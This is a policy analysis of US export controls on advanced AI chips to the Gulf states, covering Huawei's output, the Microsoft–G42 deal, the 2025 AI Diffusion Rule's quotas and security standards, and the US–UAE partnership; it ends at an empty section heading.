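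Huawei's output is growing fast. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing the market research firm IDC, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000 there, down 44 percent. US officials have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC's figures imply it shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months. Stockpiled parts from Taiwan and South Korea may explain some of the difference.

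The total is still small by American standards. An Ascend 910C performs about three-quarters as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so even if all 572,000 chips were that good, they would equal about 430,000 H100s. Google alone shipped nearly five times as much computing power in the next three months.

Very little of Huawei's output seems to leave China. The company publishes no export figures, but Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had offered possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips each, without closing a deal. The buyers had legal as well as technical reasons for caution. In May 2025, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could itself break US rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to make them.

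Whether Huawei could supply the Gulf depends on the size of the order. Matching the 35,000 GB300s in one company's 2025 license would take about 110,000 Ascend 910Cs, or a tenth of a year's shipments at the pace of early 2026. Beijing could find that many if it wanted a political success in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh badly enough. Matching 500,000 GB300s, roughly what a complete Stargate UAE could hold, would take 1.6 million 910Cs, more than Huawei ships in a year.

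### Do strict controls push the Gulf toward China?

Critics of strict US chip controls say they have helped China gain influence in the Gulf. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the US restrictions of late 2023 delayed major Gulf projects, and Chinese companies stepped in with AI platforms that carried few conditions. The American Security Project argues that broad controls gave up influence in the region to China and also drove Beijing to build up its own chip industry.

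A common argument for US leverage is that China has too little to sell. *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, an analysis in the American law and policy journal Lawfare, argues that only the US can supply advanced chips at scale, because controls on chipmaking tools limit the quantity and quality of the chips Chinese companies produce. It concludes that Washington should use this advantage to ask for more, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies.

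Chinese suppliers probably cannot yet meet demand for chips even at home, since Chinese buyers still took 678,000 chips from Nvidia in half a year. That may change. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese companies to take over nearly all of their home market. Once they have, they will want to export. US controls on sales to China probably did far more to bring about this shift to domestic chips than anything the US did in the Gulf.

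The critics have a better case on cloud services, where Chinese companies can compete without shipping many advanced chips. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, runs on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud division is helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare. But it isn't clear that looser chip controls would reverse this. ECFR notes that Alibaba opened its second data center in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the Trump administration promised the UAE large numbers of American chips. Saudi Arabia had signed several preliminary agreements with Chinese technology companies the month before. Gulf governments seem to want both American and Chinese suppliers under either policy, but the US can affect which parts of their systems stay open to Chinese companies.

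### Chips already installed and chips still to come

A chip that has reached Abu Dhabi keeps working whatever BIS later decides. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote off switch. BIS can revoke a license, fine the owner and block further purchases, but it can't easily take hardware out of another country. It needs local cooperation even to check on the chips, since its rules require officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help catch diversion, though it wouldn't stop a diverted chip from running.

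American control is stronger where American companies run the machines. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and the US government could order them to withdraw their staff and software. G42 would still have the building and perhaps the chips, but it would need other engineers and models.

Losing spare parts and technical support would do damage more slowly. In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about half of them to the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a company with 35,000 chips would have about 3,000 such faults a year. A restart would fix some of them, but others would need new parts. The company could strip some racks to repair others and would probably keep most of the site running for several years.

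By then the chips would matter much less. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers add about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as they did the year before. If the world's total grows at the same rate, a buyer that the US cut off today would see its share of that total fall by 60 percent in one year and 84 percent in two, even if none of its chips failed. It could still serve existing models but could no longer compete to train new ones, and its prices would become less competitive each year against those of rivals with newer machines.

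BIS relied on this leverage in its November 2026 rule on Chinese customers of overseas data centers. Some operators were already using installed chips to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule gives them 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable. But an operator that expects to buy more chips has a strong reason to comply rather than challenge them in court.

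This kind of leverage only works while the buyer expects more deliveries. A Gulf company would have little reason to follow the conditions on the chips it had if the US refused every new request, or if it had delivered everything at once. Annual quotas and small batches preserve the leverage by keeping the buyer waiting for the next shipment, but they make it hard for the buyer to plan a data center that takes years to build.

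### What the Gulf states can withhold

The UAE has turned down American conditions before. In 2021 it was negotiating to buy F-35 fighter jets, and the US wanted it to remove Huawei's equipment from its mobile networks. The UAE objected to the terms and suspended the talks that December, soon after ordering 80 Rafale jets from France. Two years later G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment to secure its access to American technology. The cases aren't quite alike, because a national phone network is harder to replace than one company's servers. But the UAE also had a good alternative to American fighter jets, and it had no source of leading AI chips outside the American system.

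Gulf money wins the region support in Washington, because chip companies that want Gulf orders and AI companies that want Gulf capital both have reason to lobby for licenses. Besides MGX's stake in Stargate, the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. Threatening to withdraw the money would be less effective than offering it. The largest American AI companies can raise capital elsewhere, and a fund that sold its stakes would give up some of the investments it most wanted.

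Energy gave Abu Dhabi more bargaining power before the war with Iran, when the emirate could offer electricity, land and quick permits together while American developers were struggling to connect large sites to the grid.

The US and the Gulf states depend on each other militarily. The US runs air operations from Al Udeid in Qatar and Al Dhafra in the UAE, and its Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain. Washington is unlikely to start a serious quarrel over chips with governments whose bases it needs for a war. Those governments need American interceptors to protect their cities and data centers. The war has probably made a complete break less likely, but it doesn't clearly help either side in a dispute over license terms.

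European partners can offer the Gulf a place to put chips, but they have no comparable chips themselves. ECFR describes Colosseum, a supercomputing project in Italy by G42 and the Italian company iGenius, and a planned 1.4 GW campus in France that the UAE agreed to support. Colosseum uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Building in Europe still avoids an obstacle, because shipments to France or Italy need no country-based license and the rule on company headquarters doesn't cover Gulf buyers. An Abu Dhabi fund can therefore pay for a large data center near Paris and use part of it without asking BIS for a license, as long as it accepts that the machines are far from the Gulf and under French and EU law.

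## Microsoft and G42, 2023–2024: chips in exchange for a break with Chinese suppliers

In 2023, G42 was using Huawei equipment in its data centers and owned shares in several Chinese technology companies. Over the next year it said it was getting rid of both, and in September 2024 the US government reportedly let Microsoft bring advanced AI chips into the UAE for its partnership with G42. G42 was the first Gulf company to give up Chinese suppliers for access to American AI chips. It made most of its concessions before the US government approved anything, and the approval gave Microsoft control of the chips.

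### The license requirement reaches the Gulf

The US first restricted AI chip sales to the Gulf through letters to individual companies. BIS can use such letters to require a license for certain goods and destinations without publishing a rule. In the quarter ending in July 2023, Nvidia learned that it needed licenses to sell some A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, including "some countries in the Middle East", which it didn't name, according to a securities filing quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. AMD received a similar letter, Nellis and Cherney (2023) reported for Reuters. Neither company expected much effect on its business.

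That October, BIS turned the private letters into a public rule for all sellers. The rule, summarized by the law firm Hogan Lovells, set a country-based license requirement that took effect on 17 November and covered the whole Gulf. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, now needed a license because its TPP of about 4,990 is just over the main threshold.

In July 2024, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that US officials had been delaying H100 licenses for the Middle East for several months while they worked out an AI security strategy for the Gulf. The delays affected Microsoft's project with G42. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government for "clarity and consistency", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). G42 could keep training its models in California, so the delay probably hurt its plans for data centers at home more than its research.

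### What worried US officials

The main fear was that American technology would pass through G42 to the Chinese military. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the company's work with Huawei directly with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a November 2023 New York Times investigation summarized by The Decoder. G42 had also worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In 2020, US officials privately warned Nevada against using Covid tests from this partnership. BIS put some of BGI's subsidiaries on its Entity List in March 2023. The list names foreign organizations that can't receive US-controlled goods without a license, which BIS often refuses.

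A more serious allegation became public only in October 2025. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays a Financial Times report that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei. The Financial Times' unnamed sources said China then used the technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. If the report is right, US officials already had this intelligence when they negotiated with G42, which would help explain why they wanted it to drop Huawei altogether rather than just promise to guard its American chips.

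Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made the case against G42 in a January 2024 letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). Much of the letter concerns G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who had previously held leadership positions at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. Pegasus opened a Beijing branch in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017, according to The Wire China. Gallagher asked BIS to consider adding G42 and 13 affiliates to the Entity List and, if it decided not to, to explain why within a month.

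A listing would have hurt G42 far more than a refused chip license, because American companies would have needed permission to sell it almost any controlled product. That would have endangered its existing business with Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI. BIS never listed G42, but the company had to take the possibility seriously.

### G42 sells its stakes and removes the hardware

By the time of Gallagher's letter, G42 had already started to leave China. It reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back there, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

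CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* gives the most detailed account of what G42 did. Researchers from the Washington think tank and other institutions visited the country in late 2024 for the study. A G42 representative told them that in November 2023 the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, said in February 2024 that it had sold everything it owned in China.

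Replacing the hardware took longer. G42 told the researchers that it was scrapping Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion. That is more than Microsoft invested in the company, but one representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a good deal of its value, so the real cost was lower, and G42 would have replaced some of it anyway.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurances

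Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that Smith would join the board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The companies also planned to build data centers in other countries, and a project in Kenya followed in May. Microsoft gained a large customer and a partner with money and political connections in markets where it was weak. The board seat let Microsoft follow G42's strategy but not control it, since Sheikh Tahnoon remained the controlling shareholder.

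The security promises are in a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42. They consulted both governments on the text and gave assurances to them, but the US and the UAE signed no agreement with each other on the transfer of sensitive technology. In an interview with Reuters, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), Microsoft executives described some of the terms:

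- G42 would check who its customers were and would not let Chinese companies use Microsoft's technology to train AI models.
- G42 would follow US rules as they changed.
- Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts.

The companies planned to work in two phases and leave the most sensitive transfers to the second. These included advanced chips and possibly model weights, the parameters that make up a finished AI model. The chips needed a license, but no US regulation restricted the export of AI models at the time, so any limits on transferring weights came from the contract rather than the law. Weights were also technically hard to protect. Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt them while a model was running, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault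 within a vault", a separate part of the data center with its own physical barriers.

Accounts differ on whether the contract required G42 to drop Huawei. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, describes dropping Huawei as part of the deal. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) says G42 dropped Huawei and sold the shares voluntarily, going beyond the agreement. If Chavez is right, Microsoft couldn't take G42 to arbitration for buying from Huawei again, and the only deterrent would be the US government's power to refuse the next license.

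The White House treated the removal of Huawei as the main benefit. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024).

### Objections in Congress

Some Republicans in Congress thought the administration was moving too fast on terms that nobody outside the talks had seen. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing. In July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Sullivan asking for an official intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the second phase went ahead. They claimed in the letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) that G42 still had active ties to Chinese-linked organizations,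 including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but they gave no names or evidence. They also pointed out that the UAE's president had just discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing.

They weren't asking the government to block the deal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) acknowledges that the partnership "could be very positive for America", and the letter mentions productive talks with Microsoft. But The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers* reports that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, obstructed committee staff's attempts to meet G42 during a trip to the region that July. A committee spokesperson told Reuters that Al Otaiba had cited the July letter, Alper reports.

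The companies replied that they would accept whatever rules Washington set. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company had made a commercial decision to work with American partners and understood that this meant following US export controls. Microsoft said it welcomed a debate on new laws. According to Chavez, Microsoft also switched to leasing G42 some sensitive products that it had planned to transfer. Leasing gives Microsoft more control because it can cut off a customer that breaks the terms without having to recover anything. In a later account, *Microsoft’s $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, Microsoft says it also revised the assurance agreement after consulting members of both parties.

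### What the US licensed

The US government approved the export license in September 2024, according to one of Axios's sources, but the news came out only in December. The license covered a data center that Microsoft operated in the UAE, and it required Microsoft to keep out anyone from a country under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Entity List and anyone under Treasury sanctions. For China, the ban covered people physically in the country, the government, and employees of any organization headquartered there. The license also barred using the chips to train models for people from embargoed countries, though Axios mentions no matching ban on inference.

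Neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department gave a quantity at the time. In November 2025, Microsoft said its licenses from the Biden administration had let it assemble the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. It didn't explain how it converted them. By the US performance formula, an H100 counts for a little over three A100s, so the total is equivalent to roughly 6,800 H100s. Repeating Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on that many chips would take more than five months. It was a useful amount of computing for a regional cloud service, but less than a tenth of what the US authorized for G42 alone in November 2025.

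G42 got no chips of its own from these licenses. Chavez describes the arrangement as a Microsoft-run cloud inside a G42 data center. G42 could build services on the chips as a Microsoft customer. This arrangement suited Washington, which has more authority over Microsoft than over G42. But the assurances seem to cover only G42's work with Microsoft, not what it ran on other equipment.

### What outsiders could check

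| Promise | Public evidence | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sell shares in Chinese companies | G42's statements and press reports on the new owner | Reporters and congressional staff, in part |
| Remove Huawei equipment | G42's statements and Microsoft's account | Microsoft and invited visitors |
| Keep barred people out of the data center | None | Microsoft, and US officials if the UAE agreed |
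| Refuse to train models for Chinese companies | None | Microsoft, from its customer and usage records |
| Meet US standards on security and exports | Microsoft's summary of an unpublished contract | A joint committee of Microsoft and G42 |

The promise about Chinese customers was probably the most important, and it was among the hardest to verify from outside. A Chinese company can rent computing remotely through a company registered elsewhere, and only a careful check of that company's ownership would reveal the real customer. Microsoft has more experience with such checks than almost any other company, and it could lose future licenses if it broke the license terms. But it also had reasons not to check too closely, because it owned part of G42 and wanted the partnership to grow.

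The claim that G42 removed its Chinese hardware has better support. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. But this account comes from G42's business partner, and seeing some equipment leave doesn't prove that none remains. The researchers toured a G42 data center and found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. However, the UAE embassy had helped arrange their trip, and a tour can't show who is using the chips remotely. The researchers also doubted that commercial standards in either country would protect against government hackers.

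### How complete the break was

The share sales look less impressive because, as Bloomberg reported in July 2024, G42's Chinese investments moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats that mostly concerns the Trump family's business with the UAE, treats the move as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing, but it relies on the same Bloomberg story. Earlier in 2024, before Lunate's role became public, Gallagher had called the sale a "welcome first step", according to NBC San Diego.

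The transfer to Lunate is weak evidence about the risk of chip diversion, because a small stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to anyone's chips. It is better evidence about Abu Dhabi's alignment, since the ruling family kept its Chinese investments but moved them out of the company that needed American licenses. The 2026 plan for G42 to become American-owned suggests that its ownership was still a problem two years later.

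CSIS's two other reasons for doubt seem weaker. Lunate offers a fund that holds shares in Alibaba and other Chinese companies, but it is an ordinary index fund. And China never publicly protested the removal of Huawei's equipment, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. That could point to a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi, or Beijing may have thought that one company's servers weren't worth a quarrel.

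The Emirati state-owned telecommunications company e& is a bigger gap in the break with Chinese suppliers. In 2021 it acquired 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that develops Microsoft's data centers in the UAE. In February 2024, the same month that G42's fund announced its exit from China, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei to reduce the energy use of its networks and data centers. There is no evidence that this agreement gave Huawei access to Microsoft's chips, but it shows that the change of suppliers applied to G42 and not to Emirati state companies in general.

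Emirati officials were fairly open that the break with China was limited. One told CSIS researchers that decoupling was necessary in "that isolated part of our economy" where the country worked with the US on sensitive technology. Even that narrower promise is hard to trust entirely. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose, and leaked US intelligence from 2023 suggested that construction was continuing.

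### Why the threat worked

The timing suggests that the US threat led G42 to break with China. Nvidia received its letter by July 2023, and G42 sold its Chinese stakes that November, the month the public rule took effect. G42's executives said they were leaving China to keep their American partners. But the New York Times investigation appeared in the same month, and fear of being put on the Entity List may have mattered as much as the chips, so it isn't possible to say how much the license requirement achieved by itself.

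G42 was also easy to persuade. It was already working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Cerebras, and China could not supply comparable chips in large numbers. Leaving Huawei meant replacing aging equipment with better equipment, and its shares in Chinese companies stayed under Sheikh Tahnoon's supervision. The same threat would be less likely to work on a company like e&, whose networks depend much more on Huawei, or in cases where Chinese suppliers are nearly as good and much cheaper.

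Washington gave up little in return. G42 waited about ten months after the share sales for a license that let Microsoft receive a modest number of chips. CSIS found that G42 hoped to build, alone or with other partners, 10 to 100 times as much data center capacity as its agreement with Microsoft provided for. It would need American permission for the chips in those data centers too.

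## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: quotas and security standards

Microsoft's license for the UAE took months of negotiation and covered one company's data center. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace such bargaining with a single set of worldwide rules. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups, capped the computing power that the middle group could import, and let companies exceed the cap if they met detailed security standards. BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply, which left the Trump administration to decide whether to enforce the rule. It dropped the rule two days before the deadline.

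### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to ship the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement for countries that BIS trusted. Lawyers call the three groups tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, France and Germany. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Iran. BIS would normally refuse their applications.
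- **Tier 2** was everyone else.

All six Gulf monarchies were in Tier 2, along with India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. The restriction was new for Poland and Switzerland. The Gulf states had needed licenses since 2023, so for them the rule mainly changed how BIS would decide license applications. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota, then refuse any further applications.

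The rule also made it harder for Gulf companies to get around the quota by going abroad. The Tier 1 exemption depended on where a buyer's parent company was based, so an Abu Dhabi company buying chips for a data center near Paris would have needed a license. Tier 1 buyers using the exemption had to promise not to rent their chips to customers from outside Tier 1 for training the most advanced models.

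### The quota for a Gulf state

The quota for each Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, the US measure of computing power, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The quota could double if the country's government gave the US acceptable security assurances. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would have to align its export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

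BIS measured the quota in total performance rather than the number of chips, so faster chips used it up sooner. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. The basic quota allowed only about 13,000 of them, and BIS set no schedule for raising it before 2028.

An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Security Magazine's *Biden Administration Proposes Framework for AI Chip Exports* notes that these orders didn't count toward the national quota. The exception would have suited a university or a hospital group, but it isn't clear that Gulf buyers could have used it. It excluded only Tier 3, but another section of the rule left it off the list of exceptions available for countries in Group D:4, which includes the Gulf states. The omission was probably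 a drafting mistake.

### Authorizations for data center companies

Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users". BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024, and it let an approved company receive chips without a separate license for each order. The new rule split the status into two types. Chips sent to either type of user didn't count toward the host country's quota, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

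The universal authorization allowed Microsoft and other companies from Tier 1 countries to build data centers in most of the world with one approval. They could put at most 25 percent of their computing power outside Tier 1 countries, and at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in the UAE, more than the country's basic quota.

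The national authorization was open to companies from Tier 2, such as G42 or a Saudi state company. It covered one country at a time and had a limit that rose every quarter until 2027.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One Tier 2 country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national validated company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
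| The same company, late 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS set each company's limit about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies in one country could each have the full amount. But the security guidelines made a national authorization depend on an arrangement between the US and the host government, and either could end that arrangement. A Gulf state that wanted large numbers of chips would still have had to negotiate with Washington.

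### How the limits compare with Gulf plans

The basic quota was far too small for Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that the US agreed in May 2025 to let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Even if these were only H100s, each year's purchases would be ten times the three-year quota. Humain's first order, for 18,000 chips that Nvidia described as GB300s, totaled about 1.08 billion TPP and would have exceeded Saudi Arabia's basic quota.

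The limits for validated companies come much closer to what happened. The 35,000 GB300s that the US authorized for G42 in November 2025 total about 2.1 billion TPP. If G42 had been validated, it could have received three-quarters of them by the end of 2025 and all of them from April 2026. But the 2027 limit would have allowed it only about 84,000 GB300s, while the complete 5 GW campus could hold well over a million.

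American companies could have filled some of the gap. If five of them had split the other 400,000 chips that the UAE was reportedly promised each year, each would have installed 80,000. Under the 7 percent limit, each would have needed a worldwide fleet of over 1.1 million chips of the same kind. A second year of purchases would have required fleets twice as large. The biggest cloud companies might have managed this by 2027, but smaller operators would have struggled.

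### The security standards

The standards for validated companies went well beyond the assurances in Microsoft's contract with G42, and BIS could check them itself.

The physical security standards barred windows in server halls. Each site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Owners had to track chips in transit, detect tampering and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the hardware. But if a company was state-backed, its own government would be the most likely to seize the chips, and a written procedure wouldn't be much protection against that.

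A data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services, and pass an outside assessment every year. To guard against the theft of AI models, any connection fast enough to leak a model's weights within six months had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A 405-gigabyte model like the largest Llama 3.1 would leak in six months at only 26 kilobytes per second, so nearly any useful connection would have needed such an interface.

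The personnel rules denied unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists Lebanon, Iraq, Syria, Sudan and China among the embargoed countries. Many professionals in the Gulf come from the first four, so the rule would have shrunk an already limited pool of staff.

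Companies also had to report their chip inventories twice a year, and holders of a national authorization had to give BIS lists of their customers. BIS could inspect records and sites. Applicants for a national authorization had to explain how they would prove that the chips hadn't left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. The Microsoft deal left most of these checks to Microsoft.

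It isn't certain that G42 could have qualified as a validated company. The rule would have made its break with Huawei a legal requirement, because validated companies had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. They also had to follow US limits on investment in Chinese technology. That requirement covered a company's parents and subsidiaries but didn't mention sister companies, so G42's transfer of its Chinese shares to Lunate might have been enough. A ban on ties to "military end users" could have been a bigger problem, because it didn't specify a country and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The rule also banned using the chips for arbitrary surveillance or repression of democracy, and BIS would have had to decide how to apply that ban in an absolute monarchy.

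### The control on model weights

The rule also required a license to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights are unpublished, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times as many as for Llama 3.1. BIS exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published model, so the control would have applied to fewer of the older closed models as published ones improved.

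BIS would normally refuse to license these weights to companies from outside Tier 1. An American company could still store them in its own data center in the UAE if it met the main security standards, and Gulf customers could use the model over the internet. But Microsoft, for example, couldn't have given G42 a copy. The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled chips, so a sufficiently large closed model made in Abu Dhabi would have been subject to US law even if it never left the country.

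The chip quota alone wouldn't have kept a country below the threshold. At 40 percent efficiency, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about two months

BIS therefore also barred validated companies from training such models outside Tier 1 without permission. An American company could have run the best models for millions of users from a large data center in the UAE, but it would have needed permission to train them there.

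### Arguments over the formula

The main argument for the rule was that buyers and sellers would know in advance what BIS would approve, instead of waiting months as they had in 2024. BIS would have published a running total of each country's quota, and validated companies would have known their limits through 2027. The rule would also have made it harder for a government to get special treatment through investment promises or personal connections.

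The limits were also meant to keep the most powerful computing in the United States and its closest partners, where BIS thought the risk of theft was lower. The bureau had found Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it feared that stolen model weights could spread anywhere within moments. Just Security cites an unnamed Trump administration official who thought the world's most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE. The Diffusion Rule would have prevented that. Anthropic publicly supported the rule.

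Equal quotas weren't especially fair. Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, got the same quota as India, with 1.4 billion, and a country couldn't lend its unused share to a neighbor. In Europe, the rule put only 10 of the 27 EU members in Tier 1, so companies within the single market would have faced different rules. When BIS dropped the rule, it complained that the tiers downgraded dozens of countries to second-class status.

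Industry objected to the burden. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, but that estimate didn't cover the cost of rebuilding data centers or replacing suppliers. A company with a universal authorization also had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center. Stargate UAE might have needed several approvals, because the rule required one for the operator as well as the owner of the chips.

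The weakest objection to the rule, at least for hardware in 2025, was that countries would turn to China once they reached their quotas. According to Just Security, the first announced use of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia in May 2025, involved just 3,000 chips. Most Tier 2 countries were unlikely to use 50,000 H100s. The UAE was an exception, but it wanted far more chips than Huawei could spare. Huawei's output has grown quickly since then, so the objection would have become stronger before the quotas ended in 2027.

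The Trump administration had another reason to dislike the formula, which promised every country the same number of chips in advance and so left a president little to trade for investment or political concessions. The rule allowed some bargaining over larger amounts, but its terms were mostly about security, and a Gulf government could have received its basic quota without offering anything in return.

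### Two years of partial repeal

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. While touring the Gulf that week, President Trump agreed on the much larger framework for the UAE.

For most Tier 2 countries, this removed the license requirement before it took effect. For the Gulf states, it restored the earlier license requirement, which had no cap but also no presumption of approval. Washington could now approve more chips than the rule would have allowed, or none, and the outcome again depended on negotiation.

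The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress, to examine the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS hadn't done so. The GAO can't make BIS enforce the rule, and exporters went on ignoring the quotas.

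BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The data center security standards were still in the regulations in August, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows.

The rule of 19 November 2026, which also dealt with Chinese customers of overseas data centers, finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists several license exceptions and the control on model weights among the parts removed. The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule survived, as did an exception that lets private companies outside China and other embargoed countries receive chips without a license if the chips are for developing products, building servers or storage before delivery. The exception doesn't cover companies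 that a foreign government owns outright or controls, so a Saudi or Emirati state company that wanted to assemble its own AI servers couldn't use it.

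## The US–UAE agreement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE would host the largest AI campus outside the United States and, according to press reports, could buy 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In return it would pay for data centers in the United States and bring its security rules closer to American ones. The chips still needed export licenses, and BIS took almost five months to issue the first ones under the agreement.

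Abu Dhabi had made a similar offer in 2024, when Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, proposed a 5 GW computing cluster to the Biden administration, according to Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America’s tech future?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Biden's officials refused because they thought it would send AI jobs abroad and outsource infrastructure vital to national security. Trump's negotiators, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, were both former venture capitalists and saw Gulf data centers as a way to win customers for American companies.

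### What the governments published

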